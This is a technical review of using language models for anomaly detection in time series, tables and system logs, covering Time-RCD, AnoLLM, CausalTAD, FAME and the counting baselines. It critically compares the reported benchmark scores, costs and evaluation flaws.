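
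### Training for detection without any text

Time-RCD, the pretrained network that came closest to Berghaus's short program, also learns from labelled anomalies, but its training data contains no text. In *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Lan, Le and colleagues (2025) generated 2.5 billion artificial data points to train it. Their program builds a normal series from a trend, a repeating wave and noise. It links several channels so that one affects another after a delay, then inserts one of more than 20 kinds of anomaly.

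The same shape can be normal in one series and anomalous in another. For example, a square wave is normal if it repeats throughout the series, but anomalous if it interrupts a series of regular spikes. The network therefore has to compare each stretch with the rest of the series rather than rely on memorised shapes. It can process up to 5,000 steps at once.

Training minimises two errors together:

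loss = λ × (error in rebuilding hidden stretches) + (error in labelling each step)

The constant λ sets the balance between the two kinds of training. Rebuilding hidden stretches teaches the network how time series behave. During detection, the program uses only the part that assigns labels and discards the rest. In tests by Lan and colleagues on the UCR archive, the labelling part had a VUS-PR of 0.34, while the same network's reconstruction error scored 0.04. A network trained only to label scored 0.06, so both kinds of training were necessary.

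Lan and colleagues then tested Time-RCD on 16 public data sets with four measures each, without training it on any of them. It ranked first in 38 of the 64 comparisons with other pretrained models and a simple moving variance, and in 35 of the 64 comparisons with detectors trained on each data set. The moving variance had a higher VUS-PR than Time-RCD on Numenta's data and on one of the NASA sets. Time-RCD did badly on stock prices, with a pointwise F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.96 for the best of the other pretrained models. This is because anomalies are so frequent in that data set that the network treats them as part of the normal pattern.

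No study covered here compares Time-RCD directly with ChatAD. Both learned from labelled anomalies, but Time-RCD worked on many data sets it had never seen, whereas ChatAD did no better on smart grid data than a program that always raises an alarm. The variety of the training examples seems to matter more than whether the network can also process text.

### Does pretraining on text contribute anything?

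Researchers test this with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what that part contributes. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) ran ablations on forecasters built around language models. Replacing the language model with a simple layer, giving it random weights or removing it produced forecasts that were as good or better.

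In *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2024) extended the test to anomaly detection. They tested four methods that cut a series into patches, convert each patch into a vector the same length as a token embedding, and pass these vectors through a language model. The output layer then reconstructs the series, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five data sets.

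| Method | With its language model | Same network, random weights | One linear layer instead | Language model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Fits-All | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Time-LLM | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| CALF | 84.5% | 84.9% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| S2IP | 80.9% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.0% |

Zheng and colleagues' averages suggest that the pretrained weights do about as well as random ones and that the whole language model adds less than two points. For Time-LLM, a version with 92 million parameters does nearly as well as the original with 6.7 billion. Zheng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that simpler models do better, and emphasise that the original language model came first in only 3 of 20 comparisons. But they compared six versions of each method, so even six equally good versions would win about three comparisons each.

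The measure may also hide real differences. F1 scores this high on these data sets usually come from point adjustment, which raises F1 even for random anomaly scores. One-Fits-All has an F1 of 97% on the server data here but only 49% in Hermary and colleagues' tests, where it appears as GPT4TS.

Hermary and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured AUROC, which needs no threshold, and used no point adjustment. They repeated their feature experiment with randomly initialised copies of the four language models. Averaged over the data sets and window lengths, the random copies of GPT-2, Phi-3 and Mistral scored 0.7 to 3.3 points higher than the pretrained originals. Only Qwen2 did better with its trained weights (61.5, against 60.0 with random ones), and its whole advantage came from the server data. The random copies also beat a random linear projection and a small random network.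 The architecture of a language model therefore helps to separate anomalies from normal data, apparently by combining information across time steps, but what the model learned from text mostly doesn't help.

In *TriP-LLM* (2025), by contrast, removing GPT-2 made detection worse. The method feeds patches of a series to GPT-2 through three parallel branches. However, removing GPT-2 takes away a large network as well as its training, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that training on text helped. The Turin study's fine-tuned GPT-2, which had no pretraining on time series, scored 0.692 on Yahoo's data. The study didn't compare it with a randomly initialised GPT-2, so we can't tell how much of that score came from training on text either.

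These ablations apply to methods that put measurements into the network as lists of numbers. SigLLM writes measurements as digits, and its forecasts do depend on pretraining, because a network with random weights could not continue a string of digits. Any method in which the model has to read an instruction, a maintenance note or a sensor's name also depends on pretraining. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* therefore recommends keeping language models for tasks that combine time series with reasoning about text.

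## Finding anomalies in tables

Much of a typical table is text, including column names, categories such as merchant type, and free text such as job descriptions. Classical detectors need all of this converted into numbers. A language model can take the text as input directly, along with the table's numbers written as text.

### From a row to a sentence

Consider a made-up table of card payments. Four in five are supermarket payments of around €40, and the rest are airline tickets at around €600. A new row arrives:

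| Merchant | Amount | Country |
|---|---|---|
| supermarket | 612.40 | France |

Tsai, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *AnoLLM*, use a common template that joins each column name to its value with the word "is". They first replace each number with its z-score, rounded to one decimal. If the normal amounts have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 230, the row becomes:

"merchant is supermarket, amount is 2.0, country is France."

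Rounding turns every amount from about €23.50 to €46.50 into −0.5. This loses detail, but the few remaining values recur often enough for the model to learn how common each one is. On 30 mostly numerical tables, Tsai and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 88.4 with this method and 80.0 with the raw numbers. (Guessing gives an AUROC of 50.) Dividing each column into ten groups with equal numbers of values did worse still, at 75.2, probably because the top group puts extreme values together with merely high ones.

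The column name identifies 612.40 as a sum of money rather than, say, a weight. When a table has no column names, Tsai and colleagues use the letters A, B, C and so on.

Columns have no natural order, but a language model predicts each value only from the text before it. In theory the order makes no difference, because the probability of the whole row is the same either way:

P(supermarket) × P(2.0 | supermarket) = P(2.0) × P(supermarket | 2.0)

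Suppose that one in 10,000 supermarket payments and one in four airline tickets round to 2.0. The left side is then 0.8 × 0.0001, the right side is about 0.05 × 0.0016, and both equal 0.00008. A model only estimates these probabilities, and its estimates may be more accurate in one order than in another.

The example row is odd only in its combination of values. Supermarkets are the most common merchant, and €612 is an ordinary price for a flight.

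### Asking about one column at a time

An early zero-shot method would probably miss that row. In *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a model the values of one column as a numbered list ("Data 0 is 48.10. Data 1 is 51.51.") and asked which were abnormal. They repeated this for each column and gave each row an anomaly score equal to the number of columns in which the model flagged it. The prompt left out the column names, so the model had no information about what the numbers measured.

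The experiments used 150 rows and up to ten columns from each of 30 tables in ODDS, a public collection of mostly numerical data. The GPT models date from November 2023.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| ECOD, a classical detector | 75.5 |
| GPT-4 | 74.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.7 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 60.0 |
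| Llama-2-7B | 51.1 |

Llama-2 sometimes matched values to the wrong row numbers, named rows that didn't exist or flagged everything. To correct these errors, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the two small models on 5,000 artificial lists with known answers. In half of the lists, the normal numbers came from a narrow bell curve and the anomalies from one ten times as wide. The other half contained categories. Fine-tuning raised both models' scores by 7 to 9 points, although the training data contained no real tables.

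GPT-4 came close to ECOD, but both methods examine each column separately, so neither can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. ECOD measures how far each value lies in its column's tails. On the Vowels table, nearest neighbours, which compares whole rows, scored 96.1, while GPT-4 scored 65.9 and ECOD 62.6. Nearest neighbours has a lower average than the other two because it did very badly on a few other tables. When Li and colleagues gave the language models whole rows, the results got worse.

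### Scoring a row by how improbable its text is

AnoLLM does use whole rows. Tsai and colleagues take a small language model, SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, and fine-tune it on sentences made from normal rows, shuffling the columns at each training step. They then score a new row x by how improbable the model finds its text:

score(x) = (1/r) × Σ_j Σ_k −log p(w_k | w_1, …, w_{k−1})

The inner sum runs over the tokens w_k of the row, written in column order j. The outer sum runs over r different orders, and Tsai and colleagues use 21. In the payment example, merchant and amount together contribute −log(0.00008), or 9.4, for the supermarket row. An airline ticket at the same price contributes −log(0.2 × 0.25), or 3.0, so the odd combination now scores higher.

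For tables with free text, the method divides each text column's contribution to the anomaly score by the number of tokens in that column. Otherwise, a long job description would get a high score simply because it has many tokens.

AnoLLM averaged 80.3 on six data sets of mixed types, and the best of the other detectors averaged 74.6. Splitting the results by type of data shows where that lead comes from:

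| Detector | Two data sets with free text | Four mixed tables without free text | 30 mostly numerical tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoLLM, 135 million parameters | 78.3 | 81.2 | 88.4 |
| SLAD, a neural network | 62.2 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.1 | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Isolation forest | 68.9 | 59.1 | 84.7 |

AnoLLM beats the best other detector by 9 points on data sets with free text and by about half a point on the others. The text data sets are job adverts, some of them fake, and newsgroup posts. The posts form a single column of text, so they are hardly a table. The competing detectors were also at a disadvantage because they received the text as an average of word vectors, which discards word order. A classical detector might close much of the gap if a language model converted the text into numbers first, a combination that Tsai and colleagues propose for future work.

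When Tsai and colleagues stopped shuffling the columns and kept each table's original order in both training and scoring, average performance on five mixed tables fell from 80.9 to 64.6. Averaging over many orders during scoring explains little of this difference, since on the numerical tables it added less than a point over using one order. Shuffling more likely helps during training, because it turns each row into many different sentences and makes the rows harder to memorise.

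### Putting causes before effects

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalTAD*, argue that some column orders are better than others. Their example is a job advert that offers a very high salary but requires little education. The low requirements look improbable if the salary comes first, but both make sense if the text first explains that the work is extremely hazardous.

Their method looks for such orders as follows:

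1. GPT-4 reads sample rows and proposes broader factors, such as "compensation", which combines salary and benefits. A second model gives every row a value for each factor.
2. A standard causal discovery algorithm estimates which factors influence which others, and how strongly.
3. A program turns these influences into weights w(a → b) between columns. It then looks for column orders that maximise the sum of w(a → b) over all pairs in which a comes before b, and keeps several of the best.
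4. Training then proceeds as in AnoLLM, but with these orders instead of random ones. In the final score, each column's contribution is multiplied by the number of factors the column belongs to.

With the same 135-million-parameter model, the average score on the six mixed data sets rose from AnoLLM's 80.3 to 83.4. The largest gain was on the job adverts, where the score rose from 80.0 to 87.3. The new orders alone raised the job adverts score to 84.4.

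The causal explanation is plausible but not well tested. Wang and colleagues took AnoLLM's scores from the original paper but trained their own model with a learning rate 100 times higher and for up to 18,000 steps (AnoLLM used 2,000 for most tables), so some of the improvement may come from the training settings. They also compared causal orders only with random ones. Testing the same orders in reverse would show whether the direction of cause and effect matters or whether keeping related columns together is enough.

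### Having the model write the scoring rules

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Detector*, published in August, also use a causal graph, but their language model never reads the rows it is supposed to judge. A program first summarises the normal data. It records the mean, variance and range of each numerical column and the frequency of each category, estimates which columns influence which, and picks up to 100 representative rows. Gemini 3.0 receives this summary and writes a Python program that gives any new row a score from 0 to 100:

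S(x) = S_outlier(x) + S_causal(x) + S_density(x)

The first part penalises extreme numbers and rare categories. The second adds a penalty when a column is abnormal but the columns that influence it are normal. The third is the Mahalanobis distance over the numerical columns.

These rules could still miss the supermarket payment. The second part needs at least one value that is abnormal by itself, and the third ignores categories such as the merchant. The program would catch the row only if it treated an amount two standard deviations above the mean as abnormal.

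| Detector | Mean AUROC on 12 mixed tables |
|---|---|
| Program written by Gemini 3.0 | 74.1 |
| AnoLLM | 69.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.1 |
| Isolation forest | 61.1 |

On 12 purely numerical tables, the generated programs averaged about 91, only slightly ahead of the best classical and neural detectors.

Much of the program's lead over AnoLLM on mixed tables comes from NHIS, a four-column table on which the program scored 88.5 and AnoLLM 53.4. Without NHIS, the lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.6. On a table of online purchases, Nguyen and colleagues report 60.4 for AnoLLM and 50.1 for nearest neighbours, but Tsai and colleagues had earlier reported 100 for both. This may be because Tsai and colleagues added a column for the time between a customer's sign-up and purchase, in which case that column affected the scores far more than the choice of detector did.

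It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. The prompt already specifies the three parts of the score, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the generated programs with a hand-written one of the same design. The choice of model made some difference, with programs by GPT-5.2 averaging 72.2 and those by DeepSeek V3.2 averaging 70.7. However, the programs take little compute to run because they score rows without a language model.

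### What names and descriptions add

Most public benchmarks omit the information a human expert would use. *ReTabAD* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) restores it for 20 tables by adding column descriptions and relevant background knowledge. Researchers can now remove parts of this text and measure the effect.

In October 2026, *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha) tested three ordinary language models and four "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each request contained 15 rows, a description of the data and statistics of normal rows. The table shows five of the seven models.

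| Model | AUROC with column names | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-27B, a decision model | 81.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a decision model | 80.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off | 77.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.0 | 54.6 |

Removing the names lowered all seven models' scores by 1.5 to 6.4 points. About one point of GPT-6 Luna's drop could be chance, because its score changed by about that much, to 76.3, when Zhang and colleagues sent the original request again. Removing the statistics had a larger effect, lowering the four decision models' scores by 6 to 9 points.

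Nearest neighbours, a classical detector, scored 78.8 when fitted to all the normal training rows. GPT-6 Luna scored slightly lower, and two of the decision models scored higher. The decision models improved when the request also included as many normal rows as would fit. Kev-27B then scored 86.5 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 85.7, while the best classical detector fitted to the same rows scored 78.5. This is stronger evidence for language models than the earlier studies provide, because the models are current and needed no training on the tables.

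Column order and row format had little effect on these models' overall scores, but they changed individual verdicts. GPT-6 Luna changed 16% to 19% of its verdicts with each change of format, but it also changed 13% when given the same request again. Kev-27B changed 3% to 6% with each change of format and 0.1% when given the same request again. A bank that blocks payments based on a single answer from GPT-6 Luna would therefore make some of its decisions more or less at random.

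Column names should help most when an anomaly contradicts what the columns mean, as when a patient's discharge date precedes the admission date. In *TABARD*, Roy Choudhury, Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar and colleagues built a benchmark of such cases by inserting factual, logical, temporal and other errors into existing tables. But meaningful names don't guarantee success. On a table of vehicle insurance claims with 32 columns, AnoLLM scored 56.9 at detecting fraud, CausalTAD 58.1 and the program written by Gemini 53.4, all close to guessing.

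Knowledge of language helps little when numbers have no meaningful labels. Only 10 of the 30 mostly numerical tables have column names that a person could understand. When Tsai and colleagues repeated their test on these tables with a randomly initialised copy of SmolLM, it averaged 86.7, compared with 88.4 for the pretrained model and 87.9 for nearest neighbours.

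## Finding anomalies in logs

Programmers write log messages for people to read. An engineer who sees "lost connection to storage" can tell from the words alone that something is wrong. Classical log detectors discard most of this wording, but a language model can read it. This should be a large advantage, but it is hard to demonstrate on the public log collections because simple counting already works very well on them.

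### From messages to templates

Take three made-up lines from a storage server:

- 09:14:02 disk sda write took 12 ms
- 09:14:03 disk sda write took 4870 ms
- 09:14:03 node 17 lost connection to storage

The traditional pipeline handles them in three steps:

1. Parse the messages. A parser separates the fixed wording of a message from the parts that vary. Drain, the most widely used parser, compares messages of the same length word by word and groups those that match closely enough. The first two lines share five of their six words, so they become template A, "disk sda write took * ms". The third line becomes template B.
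2. Group the messages into sequences. If the lines carry an identifier, such as a job number, the program collects all the lines with the same one. Otherwise it cuts the log by time or by number of lines. *ContraLog* (2026), for example, uses windows of 60 seconds and labels a whole window anomalous if it contains one anomalous message. The example becomes the sequence A, A, B.
3. Count or predict. A counting detector reduces the sequence to two A's and one B, and compares these counts with those of normal sequences. A predicting detector learns which template usually comes next, and raises an alarm if B rarely follows A, A.

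The second write took 400 times as long as the first, but parsing has reduced both to A. The detector also has no access to the meaning of B, and would treat "connection restored" the same way if it were equally rare. Parsing can even remove an important word. If another message read "node 17 lost connection to printer", it would match the third line in five words out of six, and Drain would probably merge the two into one template.

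When log lines are grouped into windows, an alarm doesn't identify the faulty line. *FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where an engineer had to read about 300 lines for each false alarm, which took around two and a half hours.

### From DeepLog to LogLLM

DeepLog, from 2017, applied next-word prediction to templates. Its neural network reads a sequence of templates and lists the most likely next ones, and the program raises an alarm if the actual template is not listed. LogBERT, from 2021, hides some of the templates in a sequence and has the network predict them from the context on both sides. If the network assigns the true templates too low a probability, the sequence counts as anomalous. *An Overview of Log-Based Anomaly Detection Techniques* describes these as the two main ways of turning anomaly detection into prediction. Both networks learn from normal logs,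 so they need no examples of faults. They use methods from language modelling, but their vocabulary consists of template numbers, and they never process the wording of the log messages.

LogLLM, from 2024, uses the text of the messages. A small language model, BERT, converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A larger one, Llama, then classifies the whole sequence of these lists as normal or anomalous. Each message takes one position in Llama's input instead of a dozen or more tokens, so longer sequences fit. *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models* (Chagna and Goldschmidt, 2026) reports that LogLLM has an F1 of 97 or more out of 100, and that its main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. Whether such a system can notice the slow write still depends on how the text is prepared, because many programs first replace numbers with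 a placeholder.

### Prompting and training on the same logs

Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, published in September, compared many ways of adapting a language model to logs. They used the three standard collections:

- BGL has 4.7 million messages from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, each with its own label. About 7% are anomalous.
- HDFS has 11 million messages from a distributed file system running on more than 200 machines. Its labels apply to sessions, which contain all the messages about one block of data. About 3% of the sessions are anomalous.
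- Thunderbird has 211 million messages from another supercomputer, again with a label for each, and most studies use only part of it.

Li and colleagues trained on earlier messages and tested on later ones, as a company would have to. The table shows F1.

| Method | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 60.9 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | 67.0 | 67.5 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
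| Step-by-step prompt | 65.3 | 64.9 | 52.6 | 60.9 |
| Training the output layer only | 88.0 | 69.1 | 98.1 | 85.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, trained | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.2 |

The best trained models score nearly 40 points higher than the written prompts. The prompting scores may also be too high, because Li and colleagues left out every answer that did not contain a valid label. They also don't report what share of the test sequences was anomalous. If half were, a program that flagged everything would score 66.7, higher than the average for any of the three prompts.

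Li and colleagues don't name the model they prompted, but it was probably Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023. They give each method a score that depends only on the size of its model, and the score for the step-by-step prompt exactly matches that of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B but not that of DeepSeek-7B. The result therefore shows that a small, old model does badly with a written prompt, and it shouldn't be extended to the leading models of 2026.

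Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and uses labelled examples to train a few artificial tokens, which it puts in front of the input. It scored 98.8, almost the same as LoRA, so the model could tell normal logs from anomalous ones without new weights. The written prompts probably fell short because even a few-shot prompt contains far fewer labelled examples than prompt tuning uses.

The task also didn't need a large model. RoBERTa has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B and scored within a point of it. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 made no real difference either. The GPT-2 results are more confusing. The medium-sized version scored 98.3 on BGL but only 10.3 on Thunderbird, where the next size up scored 97.9. A failed training run seems a more likely explanation than a sudden jump in ability.

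Thunderbird looks like an easy test. Li and colleagues' control, which trains only the output layer, scores 98.1, and no other method in the study does noticeably better. Most of the successful methods also have nearly the same precision, between 96% and 97%. They may all be raising the same few false alarms, either because some labels are wrong or because some normal sequences look just like anomalous ones. If so, even a better model couldn't score much higher. HDFS separates the methods more clearly, but the study includes no classical detector, so we can't tell from it whether any of these models was necessary.

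### What counting can do

The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Log Data* (Landauer, Onder and colleagues, 2022) reported that neural networks outperformed conventional methods. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) re-examined five such networks and found that they did not always work well. Their scores depended heavily on how the researchers chose the training data and grouped the log messages.

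The sharpest criticism came from *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023), which shares some authors with the survey. It examined six public log data sets and found that most anomalies have little to do with the order of events, which DeepLog and its successors try to learn. It also found that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates.

Their code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, makes the point concrete. The detectors learn from 1% of the normal HDFS sessions and then judge all the rest:

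| What the detector looks for | F1 on HDFS |
|---|---|
| A template that never occurs in the training sessions | 52.7 |
| An unusual number of messages | 53.9 |
| Unfamiliar pairs of successive templates | 85.4 |
| Unfamiliar runs of three templates | 87.7 |
| Unusual counts of each template | 95.6 |

The counting detector ignores the order of the messages but still beats the detectors that use order, and it took about three seconds. It works because anomalous sessions usually have different template counts from normal ones. More than half of all sessions have exactly the same counts, while the most common anomalous session stops after two messages. Only 316 of the 16,838 anomalous sessions match the counts of any normal session, so counts alone could in principle identify the other 98%. The cut-offs appear to be the ones that gave the best F1 on the test labels, so a user without labels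 might get somewhat worse results.

Another small program, *count vector clustering*, combines counts with the first rule in the table and flags any session that contains a new template. It misses 12 anomalous sessions and raises 376 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 98.9. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA also scored 98.9 on HDFS, although on a different selection of sessions.

Detecting anomalies in BGL takes even less. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger's code samples a random 1% of the normal messages and flags every remaining message whose template does not appear in that sample. This finds 348,532 of the 348,698 anomalous messages, with 4,912 false alarms, for an F1 of 99.3. Random sampling helps because it draws training messages from the whole recording. A detector trained only on the early part would also flag normal messages whose templates first appeared later.

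The collections have other problems. BGL and Thunderbird contain no identifiers that divide them into sequences, as *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) points out, so researchers have to invent a division, which changes the task. In Chagna and Goldschmidt's summary of the data, 38% of Thunderbird's sequences are anomalous, although most of its messages are normal. Researchers also use different parts of Thunderbird. About 0.5% of the messages are anomalous in the part that Le and Zhang used, 3.5% in the part used for *Reducing Events to Augment Log-based Anomaly Detection Models* (2024), and 7.6% in the part that Wang and colleagues used. Two public versions of BGL also give some messages different labels. The F1 scores that two papers report on Thunderbird may therefore come from quite different tests.

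### Conventional classifiers against GPT-4

*LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, April 2026) includes conventional methods. The strongest parses the messages with Drain and classifies the result with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The fourth collection, Spirit, comes from another supercomputer.

| Method | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
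| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| Drain and random forest | 95.1 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4, five examples and extra context | 93.8 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4, extra context only | 91.2 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 88.3 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain prompt | 84.1 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 |

With five examples and extra context, GPT-4 performed about as well as the random forest. The extra context was a description of the system, timing information, a list of suspicious words such as "error" and "fatal", and a fixed format for the answer. Patel writes in the introduction that this context improved performance by 8% to 12%, but in the results it adds about 3 points. Patel also describes the list of words as the most useful part. However, Patel added the parts one after another, and the list raised the score by only 0.7 points, about as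 much as each of the others.

Such a list could also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues give an example from BGL in which a message marked FATAL is labeled normal because it reports only that a user's program was too large to run.

Patel does not state how the experiments divided the data between training and testing. On three of the collections, each item is a window of 20 messages, and the next window starts one message later, so neighbouring windows share 19 messages. If Patel divided the windows at random, the trained methods were trained on near-copies of the test items. GPT-4 with a plain prompt would not have had this advantage, so the real gap between them could be smaller than the reported one.

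Patel argues that language models are most valuable when labels are scarce. With 1% of the HDFS labels, GPT-4 scored 89.1, DeBERTa 82.4 and the random forest 71.3. Oddly, GPT-4 scored higher, 91.2, with no labels. The comparison also leaves out the obvious competitor, a counting detector, which needs no examples of anomalies and scored 95.6 with 1% of the normal sessions.

GPT-4 cost $8.40 per thousand predictions and took 0.9 seconds for each, while the random forest took 0.3 milliseconds. Almost half of the conventional methods' errors on HDFS occurred on unusual sequences of normal events, and another third involved previously unseen log templates. The language models sometimes gave different answers for the same sequence. They also had trouble with abnormal numbers, such as an unusual amount of memory, because they lacked a baseline for that system.

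### Newer models, one line at a time

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models in May 2026 and asked them about single messages instead of sequences. They kept the last 15% of each log for testing. Each request contained one message and 50 to 96 examples of anomalous messages, including at least one from every template that had produced an anomaly earlier. These are therefore not zero-shot results, because the models had considerable help from labels.

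| Method | Precision on BGL | Recall on BGL | F1 on BGL | F1 on Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 99.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 100 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 100 | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.3 | 100 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| Drain and random forest | 99.9 | 20.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

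These scores are much higher than those of the older model that Li and colleagues prompted, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The models' precision was too high for them to have achieved perfect recall by flagging most lines, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.4's precision of 92.3% implies about 3,850 false alarms among 666,000 normal messages, or 0.6%.

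Wang and colleagues' system, FAME, uses a language model only once, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorts the templates into groups such as memory errors and network failures. Small classifiers based on BERT then learn to send each message to a group and judge it. FAME has the highest F1 on BGL. It raised 3,000 fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 but missed about 860 anomalies that GPT-5.4 caught, so an operator who worries more about missed faults than unnecessary inspections might prefer GPT-5.4. FAME's figures are also the best of five runs. Replacing Claude's groups with groups based on word frequencies lowered its F1 on BGL to 93.0, so most of its accuracy comes from splitting the task among small classifiers.

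On BGL, the random forest found only 20.2% of the anomalous test messages. Its only input is the message's template, and about 80% of these messages have templates that did not occur in the earlier part of the log. The forest treats messages with new templates as normal. Its recall matches the share of anomalies with familiar templates, so it found practically all of those. Adding a rule that any new template raises an alarm would catch the rest, but Wang and colleagues did not try this, so the number of extra false alarms is unknown. On Thunderbird, where all the anomalous templates had occurred before, the forest made no mistakes.

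Cost is the main objection to running a large model on every line. Wang and colleagues estimate that processing BGL's 712,000 test messages once would cost $8,373 with GPT-5.4, compared with $10.23 to set up and run FAME. Most of the $8,373 comes from sending the same 96 examples with each message, so putting many messages in one request would be much cheaper. Even then, the cost would be hard to justify for a busy system that writes millions of lines a day.

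### Security logs, rules and Random Cut Forest

The standard log collections come from large computing systems and are mostly about faults. In *From Noise to Signal* (August 2026), Henshaw and Karmakar studied logins instead. They set up a small virtual network with an ordinary Linux computer and an attacking one, and turned the login records into 75 scenarios, 51 of them anomalous. They compared three small language models with two tools that security teams use. Wazuh applies fixed rules, such as raising an alert when someone tries to log in as a user who doesn't exist. OpenSearch uses Random Cut Forest, a relative of the isolation forest that works on a continuous stream of numbers, such as the count of failed logins.

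| Detector | Anomalies found (of 51) | False alarms (of 24) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 | 47.8 |
| Wazuh rules | 16 | 1 | 47.1 |
| Random Cut Forest | 13 | 0 | 40.6 |

Llama's lead was largest on the 20 anomalies that Henshaw and Karmakar rated as borderline. It found 16 of them, while Wazuh found 4 and Random Cut Forest found 3. F1 is a poor measure here, because flagging all 75 scenarios as anomalous would score 81.0, slightly more than Qwen did. Llama's two false alarms among 24 normal scenarios are better evidence that it could distinguish anomalies from normal scenarios.

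But the language models received written summaries instead of the logs themselves. In a summary such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP", somebody had already picked out the relevant events and connected them. The prompt also listed seven warning signs, including logins from places too far apart to travel between and addresses that keep changing. Wazuh and Random Cut Forest had to work from the events or from counts of them. So the experiment shows that a small model can judge a good summary of suspicious behaviour, but not that it could find that behaviour among thousands of raw lines. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that they did not test the models without the warning signs or with less processed logs. Raw logs would also add a new risk, because an attacker can plant text in them for the model to read.

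GPT-OSS's score depends heavily on how invalid answers are counted. Only 22 of its 75 answers had the required format, and 21 of those were correct. Its F1 is 97.0 if the invalid answers are left out, as Li and colleagues did with theirs, and 47.8 if they count as failures. Two repeat runs produced 29 valid answers each. Henshaw and Karmakar could not determine what caused the invalid answers. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning first, so it may have reached their limit of 300 tokens per answer before it finished.

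### When the software changes

Software updates change the wording of logs. A new version of the storage server might write "write on disk sda finished in 12 ms" instead of "disk sda write took 12 ms". Nothing is wrong, but the parser produces a new template. A detector that flags new templates will raise an alarm at every write, and so will DeepLog, because the new template can't be on its list of likely ones. A random forest like the one in Wang and colleagues' test will instead ignore all new messages, including those about real faults.

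A model that works from the text should handle rewording better, since the old and new messages mean the same thing. The BGL results partly support this. FAME detected 97.7% of the anomalies whose templates were new, and GPT-5.4 must have found essentially all of them, since its recall was perfect. However, a fault can produce the same message thousands of times, so these 37,000 anomalous lines may contain far fewer distinct new messages. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms after an update, because the log comes from one machine over time and not from two versions of the same software.

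Li and colleagues tested changes more directly by corrupting up to 25% of the data. Their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B kept a high F1 throughout. Changes to log structure hurt performance less than changes to message meaning or training labels. Artificial corruption only roughly imitates how programmers rewrite messages.

The most relevant experiment, by Hadadi and colleagues in 2024, used logs from different versions of the same software. According to Henshaw and Karmakar, a fine-tuned GPT-3 did slightly better than conventional supervised detectors, and its lead grew as the logs changed more. However, Hadadi and colleagues were not sure that the improvement was always large enough to matter in practice, and GPT-3 is several generations old. Patel also recommends language models for changing log formats, but did not test any method on logs from before and after an update.

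Fine-tuned systems need maintenance too. After a major update, FAME's operators have to repeat the whole set-up with new labels, and they have to notice for themselves when this is needed. FAME stops parsing messages once it is running, so it can't warn them by counting new templates. Keeping a parser running alongside it would be an easy remedy, since a sudden rise in new templates across many machines usually means that somebody has installed an update.

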